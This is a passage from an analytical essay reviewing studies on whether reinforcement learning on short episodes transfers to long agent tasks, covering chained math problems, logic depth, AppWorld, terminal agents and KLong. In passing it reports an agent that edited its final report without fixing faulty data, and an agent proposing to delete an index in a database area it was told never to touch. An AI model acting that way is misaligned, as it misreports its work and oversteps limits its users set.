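Compounding errors can't explain the drop in the first row. Short tasks average three steps, so a success rate of 89.8% implies about 96.5% reliability per step. At that rate, an agent would complete seven steps 78% of the time, but the model succeeded 0.4% of the time. The length at which models failed also depended on their training tasks. A model trained on tasks of up to five steps failed at six to eight, and one trained on up to eight steps failed beyond eight.

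Men and colleagues stress that a small amount of longer data was enough to move the limit. Adding 5% of the middle-length trajectories raised success on middle tasks from 0.83% to 51.88%. These figures are higher than those in the table because they count a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds. The middle-length trajectories did almost nothing for long tasks. Adding 5% of the long trajectories raised success on long tasks from zero to only 11.46% by the same measure.

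The exact numbers may vary a lot from one training run to another. When Men and colleagues added that 5% of long trajectories to all the short and middle data, average success on middle tasks fell from 87.7% to 41.6%, and it is hard to see why a few relevant examples would do so much harm. The jumps from almost nothing to 45% or 75% are too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

In Patel's interview, Schulman suggested that a strong model might need only a few long examples. Men's result is a small-scale version of that idea, though even a few long examples would take up much of a training budget. If one episode in twenty lasted eight hours and the rest lasted ten minutes, the long ones would use 72% of the agent-hours. The same number of agent-hours would still allow about 14 times as many episodes as if all of them lasted eight hours. A developer could also build the longer examples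 by chaining short problems together, as *h1* (2025) does.

Men and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to models with different pretraining. It helped in some cases, was unnecessary in others, and failed where the pretraining data were too poor or the tasks too long. Distillation, in which a stronger teacher model grades every token of the student's own attempts, worked over a wider range of conditions. Much as in DAgger, the student gets guidance in situations it reached itself, with no need for credit assignment.

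### Why the results differ

Kim's main model and Nie's were Qwen3 models of the same size, so the amount of pretraining can't explain why one transferred and the other didn't. The two studies used different training methods, but the most important difference may be how their tasks get longer.

A Sudoku grid has 81 cells however many are empty. Once an agent has correctly filled 15 cells of a puzzle with 45 empty, it has a puzzle with 30 empty, which is what it trained on, so only the first third of the task is unfamiliar. In Nie's jobs, the unfamiliar part comes last. The first four steps resemble training, but then the tables accumulate, and the last twelve steps of a sixteen-step job are unlike anything the model has seen. Nie's experiment with the compact view supports this explanation, because changing only the view raised completions from 0 to 18. But the view also supplied a hint, and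 nobody has run the matching experiment on Sudoku by making the input grow with each move.

Training method probably matters too, since Kim's agents faced the consequences of their own mistakes during training and Nie's did not. But reinforcement learning didn't help Tong's models handle longer tasks, and Men's results suggest that it mostly strengthens abilities that began to develop in pretraining. Qwen3 was pretrained on many long texts and worked-out puzzles, so reinforcement learning on short Sudoku puzzles may have drawn on abilities that Men's model, trained only on short recipes, never had.

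The distance between training and test lengths doesn't explain the pattern. Kim's models went from at most 30 empty cells to 45, which is 1.5 times as many. Nie's completed a quarter of jobs twice as long as those they trained on and none that were four times as long. But Men's model, trained on tasks of up to five steps, nearly always failed on tasks of six to eight, a smaller relative jump than Kim's. Men's model also had to write a plan before acting, and in training on short tasks it had never written one with more than five steps. Even so, in a separate comparison, writing a plan first raised average success over acting directly by 9 percentage points on short tasks and 46 on long ones.

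### From toy tasks to large models

These experiments show that a model can be almost perfect on short tasks and close to guessing on tasks a few steps longer. So for small models, it isn't safe to assume, as the short-episode view does, that multiplying per-step reliability predicts success on longer tasks.

Larger models may have much less trouble. Without training on the data jobs, the 27-billion-weight Qwen model completed 19 of 20 eight-step jobs and 16 of 20 sixteen-step jobs in the full view, while an untrained 8-billion-weight model completed 1 and 0. The larger model made rejected calls in every sixteen-step job, but it continued after them and usually finished. Similarly, Sinha and colleagues found that the largest models hardly got worse over 100 turns of the running sum.

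None of these studies cleanly tests whether training on short tasks transfers to long ones in a model of that size. Nie and colleagues trained the 27-billion-weight model on data jobs of each length but tested it only on the length it had trained on, and in ScienceWorld task length varied with the kind of experiment. According to labindex, Kim and colleagues checked their findings on a 4-billion-weight model, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash. OpenAI and Google keep the weights of the last two private, so running them on longer puzzles gives little evidence about what training on short ones would do.

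Mistakes also do unusually little harm in some of these tasks. Nie and colleagues took an 8-billion-weight model trained on correct sixteen-step jobs and forced a rejected call after the fourth step. The model still finished all 50 jobs. Ross and Bagnell's argument suggests that a model trained only on correct actions should struggle after an error, but the rejection left every table intact, so the model faced almost the same decision as before. An agent that had overwritten the wrong table would have faced a situation it had never seen.

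The lengths are also short. Nie's test reached at most four times the training length. A developer who trained an agent on ten-minute episodes and wanted it to work for eight hours would need the training to transfer to work 48 times as long, where the later steps aren't all of the same kind as the early ones.

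## Training on long problems assembled from short ones

Men and colleagues' results suggest that a model may need only a few longer examples. One easy way to produce them is to join short problems together. A developer who has 200 short problems with known answers can make 39,800 ordered pairs from them, and nearly eight million chains of three, without writing any new problems.

"Training on short tasks" can mean training on problems from a collection of short ones, or giving the model its reward soon after it starts an attempt. A model that must solve five linked short problems before it gets a reward is training on short problems in a longer attempt. Chaining problems this way saves a developer the cost of writing long tasks and the tests that score them, but the developer still has to pay to run the longer attempts.

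Three studies have trained models on long problems assembled from short ones. The models used no tools in training, so an episode is one written answer, and its length is the number of linked problems or tokens in it.

### A chain of word problems

In *h1*, Sumeet Motwani, Alesia Ivanova and colleagues started from GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems for children of about 12. They linked the problems into chains by replacing a number in each later problem with a value calculated from the previous answer. In one chain, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, so she makes $10. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that, or $100. She has half the price, her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice that, so she still needs 100 − 50 − 15 − 30 = $5.

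The prompt contains the whole chain, and the model gets a reward of 1 only if its last answer is right. If it treats the 50 minutes as a full hour, it calculates that Weng makes $12, the wallet costs $120, and Betty needs $15. It gets a reward of 0, although it solved the second problem correctly with the number it had.

The main experiment used Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a model with 3 billion weights. Motwani and colleagues trained it for 200 updates on single problems, then trained the best version for 200 updates on pairs, and continued in the same way up to chains of five. Each stage used 200 problems or chains, with 16 attempts at each. The maximum answer length rose from 768 tokens for one problem to 1,536 for four or five.

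### Better at single problems, no better at chains

Before training, the model solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved about 69% of pairs (0.828²), but it solved only 35.1%. Solving a pair normally requires solving the first problem, so the model solved the second only about 42% of the time after solving the first.

More practice on single problems hardly changed this. The table compares that practice with training on increasingly long chains, using the same amount of computing for both. The last column shows the results expected from a model that solves 86.0% of single problems if its errors were independent.

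| Problems in the chain | Untrained | Trained on single problems | Trained on one to five problems | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 86.0% | – |
| 2 | 35.1% | 37.1% | 58.5% | 73.9% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 21.4% | 36.4% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 9.8% | 47.0% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 29.8% |

The two trained models were about equally good at single problems, but one solved far more chains. This is good evidence that solving a chain takes something besides accuracy on its individual problems. Even the model that solved more chains was far below the prediction and almost never solved a chain of eight.

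In one failed chain of five problems, the untrained model solved the first three correctly. Its third answer was $20, and the fourth problem used that number as 20 gallons of root beer. The model divided 20 by 4 too early, leaving 5 gallons, and later subtracted three party guests from the remaining gallons. Its final answer was −20 instead of 25. The trained model solved the same chain. Some of these errors come from losing track of a value, but subtracting guests from gallons is an ordinary reasoning mistake.

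How the researchers built the chains may matter too. They also chained harder problems from a collection called MATH for a model with 7 billion weights. There, they rewrote a number in terms of the previous answer without changing its value, whereas the GSM8K chains gave every later problem new numbers. The untrained model solved 74.0% of single problems and 52.6% of pairs, close to the 54.8% expected if errors were independent. It solved 26.0% of chains of four, compared with an expected 30.0%.

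Training on single problems helped more with so small a shortfall. It raised the model's average score over the four lengths from 45.5% to 47.8%, while training on chains raised it to 50.7%. The two experiments used different models, problems and methods of joining the problems, so it isn't clear which difference shrank the gap.

### Why the chains grow gradually

After Motwani and colleagues trained the smaller model only on chains of five, it solved 1.5% of them, fewer than before training. When they trained it on a random mixture of lengths instead, it solved no chains of five and only 12.7% of pairs.

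As with the Sudoku puzzles, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If all chains are equally hard, a 3.6% success rate gives a 44% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts at a chain. After training on chains of up to four, the model solved 9.2% of chains of five, which gives a 79% chance under the same assumption.

*h1* gives a more general version of this argument. The useful signal in a batch of N attempts is roughly proportional to N times the success rate. The success rate falls exponentially as chains get longer, so training directly on long chains takes exponentially larger batches. If the model has already mastered shorter chains, the batch needs to grow only in proportion to chain length. The proof assumes that each position in a chain depends on separate weights, so practice on short chains can't improve the skills that later positions need. That is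 close to assuming the long-episode view, so the proof can't show that long chains are necessary, though it is a good reason to begin with short ones.

The results only partly fit that assumption. Training on chains of up to three raised success on chains of five from 3.6% to 8.6%. Adding chains of four raised it to 9.2%, and adding chains of five raised it to 9.8%. So about four-fifths of the gain on chains of five came before the model trained on any chain longer than three.

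A developer may also need few of the longest chains. In a separate test with chains of up to four problems, the researchers cut the number of four-problem chains from 100 to 25 and added more short ones. When training continued until accuracy stopped rising, success on four-problem chains was 15.5%, compared with 16.6% for the original mix. The new mix took about a third more training tokens, so using fewer long examples required more computing.

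### Transfer to contest problems

The model trained on chains also improved on math problems that were not chained together. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, its score rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, or from about one and a half to about three of the 30 problems. The model trained on single problems scored 6.9%. On a set of logic puzzles, the score rose from 22.9% to 47.1% after training on chains and fell to 12.4% after training on single problems. Scores on geometry puzzles fell slightly after training on chains.

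Motwani and colleagues argue that the training taught the model new abilities. They gave each model 128 attempts at chains of six, seven and eight problems, and the chain-trained model still did much better than the untrained one, while practice on single problems brought almost no improvement. But 128 attempts can't establish that a model lacks an ability. A model that solves a chain once in 1,000 attempts would fail all 128 about 88% of the time, so training could have made a rare success common.

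### Large reasoning models on chained problems

The models in *h1* were small and didn't reason at length. *R-HORIZON* (Yi Lu, Jianing Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 reasoning models, some of them among the strongest of that year, on chains of problems. Linking the problems doesn't change the value of any number in them. In one chain, the first answer is 809, and the second problem describes a walk that takes "the first answer minus 805" hours, which equals the 4 hours in the original problem. A model gets credit only if all its answers in a chain are right.

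DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of the AIME 2025 problems separately and 24.6% of chains of five. If its errors were independent, it would have solved about 51% of the chains. The largest Qwen3 reasoning model fell from 92.3% to 29.2% on the same contest, against a prediction of about 67%. On AIME 2024 it fell only from 93.7% to 69.2%, close to the predicted 72%. The chains were equally long and the model was about equally good at the separate problems, so chain length alone can't explain the difference. Lu and colleagues suggest harder problems as the reason. Memorization might also raise scores on chains, because a model that has seen a problem before can answer it without the earlier answers. Lu and colleagues found that some models got the last problem right after getting an earlier one wrong, and they suspect that those models had been trained on the problems.

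The researchers found that most errors were in solving the individual problems, and few were in the arithmetic that passed results between them. Models often stopped after answering only some of the problems. A model with 7 billion weights typically went wrong 4,000 to 6,000 tokens into its answer, and one with 32 billion at 8,000 to 10,000 tokens. More than half of the answers never returned to an earlier problem to check it. When the researchers removed the links and just listed the problems, the smaller model did better than on linked chains but still worse than predicted. Part of the loss therefore comes from having to write one long answer, whether or not its parts depend on each other.

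Lu and colleagues then trained the smaller model, R1-Qwen-7B, on contest problems, either separately or in chains, and left out chains it had little chance of solving. MATH-500 in the table is a set of 500 competition problems, mostly easier than those in AIME.

| Training of R1-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024, single problems | AIME 2024, pairs | MATH-500, chains of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 16.4% | 11.8% |
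| Single problems | 57.9% | 16.7% | 8.4% |
| Pairs | 65.4% | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Chains of four | 62.9% | 34.8% | 50.6% |

As in *h1*, training on single problems improved accuracy on single problems and little else. The model solved 57.9% of single problems, which predicts 33.5% on pairs if success on each problem is independent, but it solved half that many. Training on pairs halved the gap between predicted and actual accuracy. Training on chains of four transferred well to chains of eight, where the model solved 50.6% against a prediction of about 64%.

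These episodes may not have been any longer in tokens. During training, the model learned to use fewer tokens per problem, and its answers to chains became about as long as another model's answers to single problems. Each update also took about the same time. So with longer chains, each reward covered more linked problems with little extra running time, which is unlikely to be possible when an agent has to wait for real programs to finish.

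The reward for a pair normally depended only on the last answer. When Lu and colleagues rewarded the model only if both answers were right, success on AIME 2024 pairs rose from 34.1% to 38.8%. Checking every answer in a chain is easy because the developer already has them all, and it avoids rewarding a model that got the last answer by remembering the problem.

### Deeper proofs and richer logic

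Making a chain of word problems longer also makes it more varied. Tianle Wang, Zhaoyang Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, separated length from variety using ScaleLogic, a program that generates logic problems. Each problem gives facts and rules with made-up words, such as "Alice is abcde" and "If Alice is abcde, Alice is bcdef", and four possible conclusions, only one of which follows. For each of the other three, the program builds a complete proof and then breaks it by removing or altering one fact or rule. A problem's depth is the number of layers of inference between the given facts and the conclusion. The simplest problems use only if-then rules, and richer versions add "and", "not", "or" and "for all" in turn.

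The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion weights, on problems of every depth from 1 to D. They counted the updates T that it needed to get 90% of new problems right, and found

$$T \propto D^{\gamma}$$

where the exponent γ depends on the kinds of rule.

| Rules in the problems | γ | Updates needed when depth doubles |
|---|---|---|
| If-then only | 1.05 | 2.1 times as many |
| With "and" | 1.67 | 3.2 times |
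| With "and" and "not" | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
| All five kinds | 2.60 | 6.1 times |

Such growth is much more manageable than exponential growth, although each update also takes more compute if deeper problems need longer answers. The formula describes results over a limited range of depths, mostly from one training run per setting, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that it holds beyond that range.

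The order of training mattered here as well. For problems with "and" rules, γ was 1.33 when depth rose gradually, 1.70 with a uniform mixture of depths, and 2.36 with only the deepest problems. Quadrupling the depth would take about 6 times as many updates with a gradual rise and about 26 times as many with only the deepest problems. Even the latter is far slower growth than the exponential growth that *h1* derives for direct training. One likely reason is that a guess among four conclusions is right a quarter of the time, so rewards never disappear, whereas a model can't guess the numerical answer to a chain of word problems.

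Training to a given depth helped on deeper problems, but only up to a limit. Models trained to depths of 12 and 14 did no better than guessing at about three times those depths. Training on deeper problems raised the limit roughly in proportion.

The logic problems also improved the model's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning. Training with all five kinds of rule raised the score from 49.4% to 60.1%, while training with if-then rules alone stopped helping at around 52%. The difference remained when the models were compared after about 100 updates each, with gains of 6.3 and 2.3 points. Long proofs built from one simple kind of inference helped the model little on other tasks. A developer who lengthens tasks by repeating the same kind of work might get equally little benefit.

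### Which view of training this supports

These results count against the strongest version of the short-episode view, that an agent trained on the pieces separately can then do the whole task. In *h1* with GSM8K problems and in *R-HORIZON*, training on single problems improved performance on those problems but barely changed success on chains. The results only partly support the long-episode view because, at least for these models, training episodes had to contain several linked problems but could be shorter than the target task. Training on chains of up to three problems gave most of the gain on chains of five, and training on chains of four transferred to chains of eight.

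The answers in these studies were short by the standards of agents, with a limit of 1,536 tokens in *h1* and 40,000 in *R-HORIZON*. At 1,000 tokens every 20 seconds, the rate assumed in the earlier file-conversion example, 40,000 tokens take about 13 minutes. So the studies don't show whether 13-minute training tasks would be enough to prepare a model for an eight-hour job, or whether the training tasks would have to last hours.

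The chains also leave out much of what makes long work hard. The prompt lists the problems in order, so the model never has to make or change a plan. It carries only a single number from one problem to the next, and that number is either right or wrong. An agent in a software project carries forward a whole body of code, including choices that no test has checked. As in the running-sum test, the model can always recalculate a wrong number.

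A developer could bring some of this into training by chaining agent tasks in one shared workspace. For example, the agent that built the online shop's order table would then have to list orders from it, and would lose the reward if it had left out the time zone. This works only when the later task depends on something the earlier task's test didn't check. Joining tasks at random might produce some such pairs, but none of the three studies tried it. Their code problems don't test this either, because Lu and colleagues placed them side by side without linking them. They fed numerical answers from one problem into the next, but that is hard to do with code, because the answer is a program that has to run before anyone can check it.

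## The case for training on full-length episodes

In the chained-problem studies, models had to practice on several linked problems, but not on chains as long as the target task. Supporters of long-episode training think that real work requires more than this. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Long tasks need skills that short tasks don't exercise.
- Reinforcement learning strengthens only behavior that changes the reward within an episode.
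- So an agent can learn those skills only in long episodes.

### Skills that short tasks may leave out

Suppose an agent has eight hours to move a company's customer records to a new database. In the first hour, a manager tells it never to change the payments tables, and the agent must still follow that instruction in the seventh. It has to decide how long to spend cleaning up bad records before it starts the move, and when the result is good enough to hand over. It also has to prepare for events it can't predict, such as a colleague renaming a column halfway through. Long tasks like this may require an agent to keep track of earlier decisions, budget its effort, know when to stop, and plan for the unforeseen. A two-minute task may hardly need any of these skills.

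One way to test the list is to see why agents fail as tasks get longer. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) took more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. They measured a task's length by the fewest actions needed to complete it. Buying wireless headphones under $200, for example, takes eight actions. They lengthened tasks by adding required steps or joining several tasks together, and collected more than 3,100 runs from versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.

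A language model then sorted the failures into seven types. On a test set of 40 runs, its agreement with a human annotator was 0.84, compared with 0.61 between two human annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Wang and colleagues classify three of the failure types as rare in short tasks. An agent may overlook an instruction that is still in its view, lose early information because the conversation has grown too long for the model to read at once, or let an early mistake spread through later work. The other four types are poor planning, false assumptions, misread instructions and failure to notice changes in the environment. These occur in short tasks too, but longer tasks often make them worse.

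| Candidate skill | Closest type of failure | Mostly in long tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of earlier decisions | Overlooked instructions, lost information | Yes |
| Budgeting effort | No type of its own | – |
| Knowing when to stop | Poor planning | No |
| Planning for the unforeseen | Unnoticed changes, poor planning | No |

Keeping track of earlier decisions is the only skill that clearly matches a failure specific to long tasks. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments part of a database, and much later the agent proposes deleting an index there, even though the instruction is still in the conversation. But Wang and colleagues think a scaffold should track such constraints explicitly, and they don't recommend more training for this.

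The two memory problems also account for a minority of failures, at most 27.5%, which is the combined share of overlooked instructions, lost information and false assumptions. That figure pools tasks of different lengths, and Wang and colleagues report that memory failures become more important as tasks get longer. They report the same for planning failures, which also happen in short tasks.

The failures do include not knowing when to stop, but it is classified under planning. In one incident, two deployed email agents relayed messages to each other indefinitely because neither had a plan for ending the exchange. A short episode could reproduce this failure. The closest case to a budgeting failure is one in which agents kept saving large attachments until the mail server stopped working. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agents having no record of how much they had already stored.

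This test is weaker than it looks, because the tasks may be too short to need the other skills. An agent that buys headphones in eight actions has little effort to budget, even with a few permission checks added. So the missing categories don't show that budgeting is easy, or that short episodes teach it.

The way success declined is slightly better evidence for the premise. Success usually held up over the first few extensions and then dropped sharply. If every added step had the same chance of failing, success would have fallen by the most percentage points over the first extensions. The later steps were therefore harder in some way, but a crowded memory would explain that as well as a missing skill would.

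### What a short episode rewards

The premise about reinforcement learning follows from the training formula. Training doesn't consistently encourage or discourage an action whose effects arrive after the episode ends, as with the missing time zone in the online shop.

For some skills, short episodes may even teach the opposite of what long tasks need. Suppose an accident destroys the agent's work once every 100 hours on average, and a backup takes one minute. In a ten-minute episode, the chance of an accident is about 0.17%, so a backup can raise the success rate by at most 0.17 percentage points. If losing a minute lowers the success rate by one percentage point, training teaches the agent to skip the backup. In an eight-hour episode, the chance of an accident is nearly 8% and losing a minute hardly matters, so training teaches the agent to make the backup.

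A budget of 100,000 agent-hours includes about 1,000 accidents, whether the developer divides it into short episodes or long ones. When an accident happens, the agent has had an average of five minutes to prepare in the ten-minute episodes and four hours in the eight-hour ones. A developer could make accidents far more common in short episodes, but only the kinds of accident that somebody has thought of.

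Short episodes can teach an agent something about long periods. Replying to an email about a late delivery takes a few minutes, but a good reply depends on knowing how suppliers and contracts work over months. Training on such replies rewards that knowledge, and pretraining supplies much of it, since histories and project reports describe events that lasted years. But knowing what usually happens in a long project is different from running one. A short episode can reward an agent for predicting that an unpaid supplier will stop delivering next month, but not for having paid the supplier in time.

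What an agent can learn from short tasks also depends on what it can see. If it can see everything relevant and predict the next minute, it can predict the next day one minute at a time. Work with people is harder, because a client may be losing patience for weeks before showing it.

### Two hours before anyone knows

Patel's version of the argument is about the time each attempt takes. In an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he doubted a forecast by Douglas and Bricken that, by the end of 2026, an agent would be able to do someone's taxes, including searching their email and orders, chasing missing invoices, deciding what counts as a business expense and submitting the form. One of his reasons was that an agent might have to work at a computer for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had done the job right, which he thought should slow progress.

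Two-hour episodes would yield 50,000 rewards from the earlier budget of 100,000 agent-hours and allow at most 12 updates a day. Patel's other reasons were that agents that use a screen have to process images, which takes more computing than text, and that there is no large collection of recorded computer use for pretraining. He put even odds on an agent doing a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, a job he thought would take a competent manager a week.

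Patel acknowledged that he isn't an AI researcher. He also allowed that pretraining on text might already teach models a lot about how software interfaces work, or that reinforcement learning might not need much data. But he assumed, without argument, that training attempts have to get longer as tasks do, which advocates of training on short episodes deny.

Even if attempts have to get longer, a developer may not have to wait until the end to score them. A program could check after ten minutes whether the agent has found a particular invoice, and later whether it has added up the expenses correctly. These checks miss omissions, such as failing to look for a receipt, unless the developer already knows the receipt exists.

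Greenblatt replied below the essay to Patel's separate claim that models can't learn on the job as people do. He argued that reinforcement learning works worse for AI models than for people because models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each update, which matters most when outside feedback is rare. He thought models were improving at both. If he is right, agents could learn from two-hour episodes in fewer attempts, because they could work out why they failed.

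### Breadth instead of length

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that developers don't need to train a model on every skill it will need. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he compared reinforcement learning with the early history of pretraining. He recalled that OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of stories and generalized poorly to other text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and could do things nobody had trained it to do. For example, when Amodei gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, though not very well.

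Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going the same way, from math contests to code and then to many other tasks, and that models will generalize better as the range grows. Patel asked why companies build so many training environments for particular programs if models are supposed to learn on the fly. Amodei answered that Anthropic doesn't use such environments to cover each skill, but to get varied data so that the model will generalize.

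This is a reply to the premise that reinforcement learning improves only what it rewards. But Amodei's comparison was about the variety of tasks and didn't address episode length, so it can support either view. If length is just another way tasks differ, then a model trained only on short episodes resembles GPT-1, which was trained on only one kind of text, and the broad training Amodei recommends would include some long episodes.

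He was also least certain about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a basic scientific discovery or writing a novel. All of these take a long time. He said that Anthropic already sees substantial generalization from tasks it can check to tasks it can't. But he gave no figures, and his company sells the models.

Schulman told Patel in 2024 that training on longer projects would help a lot, but that a strong enough model might need few long examples or none. His remarks are compatible with both views. He was comparing longer projects with the single-step data that was usual then, so he gave a reason to train on longer episodes, but not necessarily on episodes as long as the target task.

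### Complete attempts in simulated apps

The most direct claim that short episodes do harm comes from *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), which examines why small models seem to stop improving when their only reward comes at the end of a long task. The paper attributes this to common shortcuts in training. Developers cut episodes short, drop the hardest tasks and allow few attempts at each task, so the model rarely sees complete attempts of its own in which it recovers from errors.

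Researchers trained Qwen3-14B on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps that an agent operates by writing Python code. The model made 32 attempts at each task before every update, 259,200 in all, with up to 50 steps and about 32,000 tokens per attempt. Its success rate on new tasks rose from 22.8% to 79.5%. They then retrained the model six times, each time changing one part of the method.

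| Change to the method | Effect on success, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two updates from each batch of attempts instead of one | −17.4 |
| 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | −16.4 |
| No penalty for drifting away from the original model | −7.0 |
| No training on the hardest tasks | −6.0 |
| Equal weight for every attempt, whatever its length | −5.4 |
| Partial credit for passing some of the tests | −1.8 |

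None of these changes shortens the episodes, so the table doesn't test the claim about shortened episodes. The closest test is the change that gives every attempt equal weight. It makes an action in a 50-step attempt count only a fifth as much as an action in a 10-step attempt, which reduces the influence of the long attempts in which recovery happens. The resulting drop of 5.4 points suggests that the model learns something useful from long attempts. But the researchers ran each version only once, so they can't tell how much of any difference comes from chance in training.

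The large effect of group size also matters for long tasks. On a task the model solves 5% of the time, a group of 8 attempts contains both a success and a failure 34% of the time, and a group of 32 does so 81% of the time. Larger groups can therefore make up for rare successes without shortening the task, though going from 8 attempts to 32 takes four times the compute. The researchers acknowledge that the smaller groups also gave the model a quarter as much practice overall, so the 16.4 points are an upper limit on the effect of having more groups with both successes and failures.

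The researchers limited training episodes to a length that covered the successful attempts at hard tasks in a pilot run. They didn't go longer because longer episodes take more compute and more often end without a usable result. When they raised the limits to 100 steps and about 61,000 tokens at test time, success rose from 79.5% to 83.2%. Most of the gain was on the hardest tasks and on apps the model hadn't seen in training.

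The untrained model gained more percentage points from the higher limits, going from 22.8% to 32.4%, so the trained model's gain may not be transfer from shorter episodes to longer ones. Some attempts probably ran out of steps, since training attempts averaged 42.5 steps against a limit of 50. The higher limits let the trained model solve 18% of the tasks it had been failing and the untrained model 12%, a small difference. The experiment does show that training with a 50-step limit didn't stop the model from making use of a 100-step limit.

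### Copying more of each run

*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* does vary length, although its researchers, Cuong Dang, Hoang Anh Just and Ruoxi Jia, used imitation instead of reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-8B to copy about 59,400 completed command-line runs by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. They trained four versions on the same runs with different cutoffs, from the first 4,096 response tokens of each run to the first 16,384. At the rate assumed in the earlier examples, 1,000 tokens every 20 seconds, the shortest cutoff is under a minute and a half of writing and the longest is about five and a half minutes. Each version then attempted every Terminal-Bench task eight times.

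| Response tokens kept per run | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Successes in which an error appeared first | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Training time (hours) | 10 | 22 | 35 | 51 |

The 4K model tended to give up early. In a task to repair a web scraper, it dismissed the bug's effect as acceptable, or edited the final report without correcting the faulty data. One likely reason is that its training included the endings only of runs that finished within 4,096 tokens, so it had no examples of an agent finishing after a long struggle.

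Models trained to imitate longer runs recovered from errors more often. In one task, the agent has to update an old Fortran program, and the first build has to fail before the agent can repair it. The 4K model succeeded in two of eight attempts, the 8K and 12K models in three each, and the 16K model in seven.

The 16K model sometimes kept going for too long. On the web scraper, it succeeded in five of eight attempts, while the 8K model succeeded in all eight. In several failures it had a working script, noticed a minor formatting problem, and either repeated the same correction or introduced a new error that broke the script. On a text-editor task, it succeeded three times and averaged 23 steps per attempt, while the 8K model succeeded five times and averaged 13 steps. With eight attempts per task, a difference of two successes could be chance, but the average length of successful attempts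 across all tasks also rose, from 10.8 steps for the 12K model to 12.7 for the 16K model.

So the length of the runs a model copies affects when it stops, which is one of the four candidate skills. But longer runs made the model more persistent whether or not the task needed it. An outcome reward could correct this, even in episodes of a few minutes, because an agent that breaks a working script loses the reward.

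### Time limits of two, four and six hours

*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on some of the longest episodes in published research. The agent reads a machine-learning paper and must write code that reproduces its results. A judge model scores the code from 0 to 100 against a detailed checklist. A complete attempt can take more than 12 hours, and Liu and colleagues considered reinforcement learning on attempts that long infeasible.

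Liu and colleagues first trained a model with 106 billion weights to imitate thousands of runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The runs were too long for the model to read at once, so the researchers cut each one into overlapping pieces and put the task and the paper at the start of every piece. The agent's average score on PaperBench, a benchmark of 20 papers, rose from 38.63 to 55.92. Its attempts grew from about 115 turns to 733, and from an hour and a half to almost nine hours.

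Reinforcement learning followed in three stages, with time limits of two, four and six hours. The score rose to 57.29, then 58.65, then 62.59, a gain of 6.67 points over the three stages. Because the judge gives partial credit, an agent that hits the limit can still earn a reward for the code it has written. This avoids some of the wait that worried Patel. But attempts that hit the same limit also finish together, so the judge had a queue of work while the machines that run the agents stood idle, until Liu and colleagues let those machines start the next round early.

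The rising scores support long episodes less clearly than they seem to, because the training episodes, though very long by current standards, were shorter than the task. Before reinforcement learning, attempts lasted almost nine hours on average. The six-hour limit covered about two-thirds of that time. The two-hour limit covered less than a quarter, and the score still rose.

The larger gain, 17 points, came from copying pieces of long runs. Each piece was short enough for the model to read at once, yet the agent learned to keep working for hours. The pieces included later parts of the work, which no short task would have shown the model. A model may therefore need to see the seventh hour of a project, but not need to work through the first six hours in the same episode.

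Liu and colleagues' scaffold also avoids part of the problem of knowing when to stop, because it doesn't let the agent declare the task finished early. If the agent could learn persistence only from long episodes, a rule this simple shouldn't be able to replace any of it.

### Length, difficulty and amount of practice

When a developer lengthens episodes, the tasks often get harder and the model usually gets more training. Either change alone could improve the agent.

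| Study | Did length vary? | Same tasks at every length? | Same amount of training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Explore More, Drift Less* | No | – | – |
| *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories* | Yes, 4K to 16K tokens | Yes | No, longer runs contain more tokens |
| *KLong* | Yes, 2 to 6 hours | Same kind of task | No, each stage adds to the last |

The AppWorld results suggest how large the other two effects can be. With the same limit on episode length, leaving out the hardest tasks lowered the success rate by 6.0 points, and making a quarter as many attempts lowered it by 16.4. The model and tasks differ from *KLong*'s, so these drops aren't strictly comparable with its 6.67-point gain, but they are large enough that extra practice could explain a gain of that size.

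The stages in *KLong* follow one another, so the agent had more practice by the end of each. The six-hour stage gave the largest gain, 3.94 points compared with 1.37 for the two-hour stage. If both stages had the same number of episodes and most episodes hit the limit, the six-hour stage used about three times as many agent-hours, and the gain per agent-hour was about the same. A second run that continued with two-hour episodes for as many agent-hours as the six-hour stage would have shown whether the longer limit mattered.

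Liu and colleagues also tested whether the final agent did better on other work than the agent trained only by imitation. The final agent fixed 314 of 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, while the imitation-trained agent fixed 304. It also completed 8 of 48 hard command-line tasks, compared with 7, and 23 of 300 security tasks, compared with 15. Each improvement is small enough to be chance.

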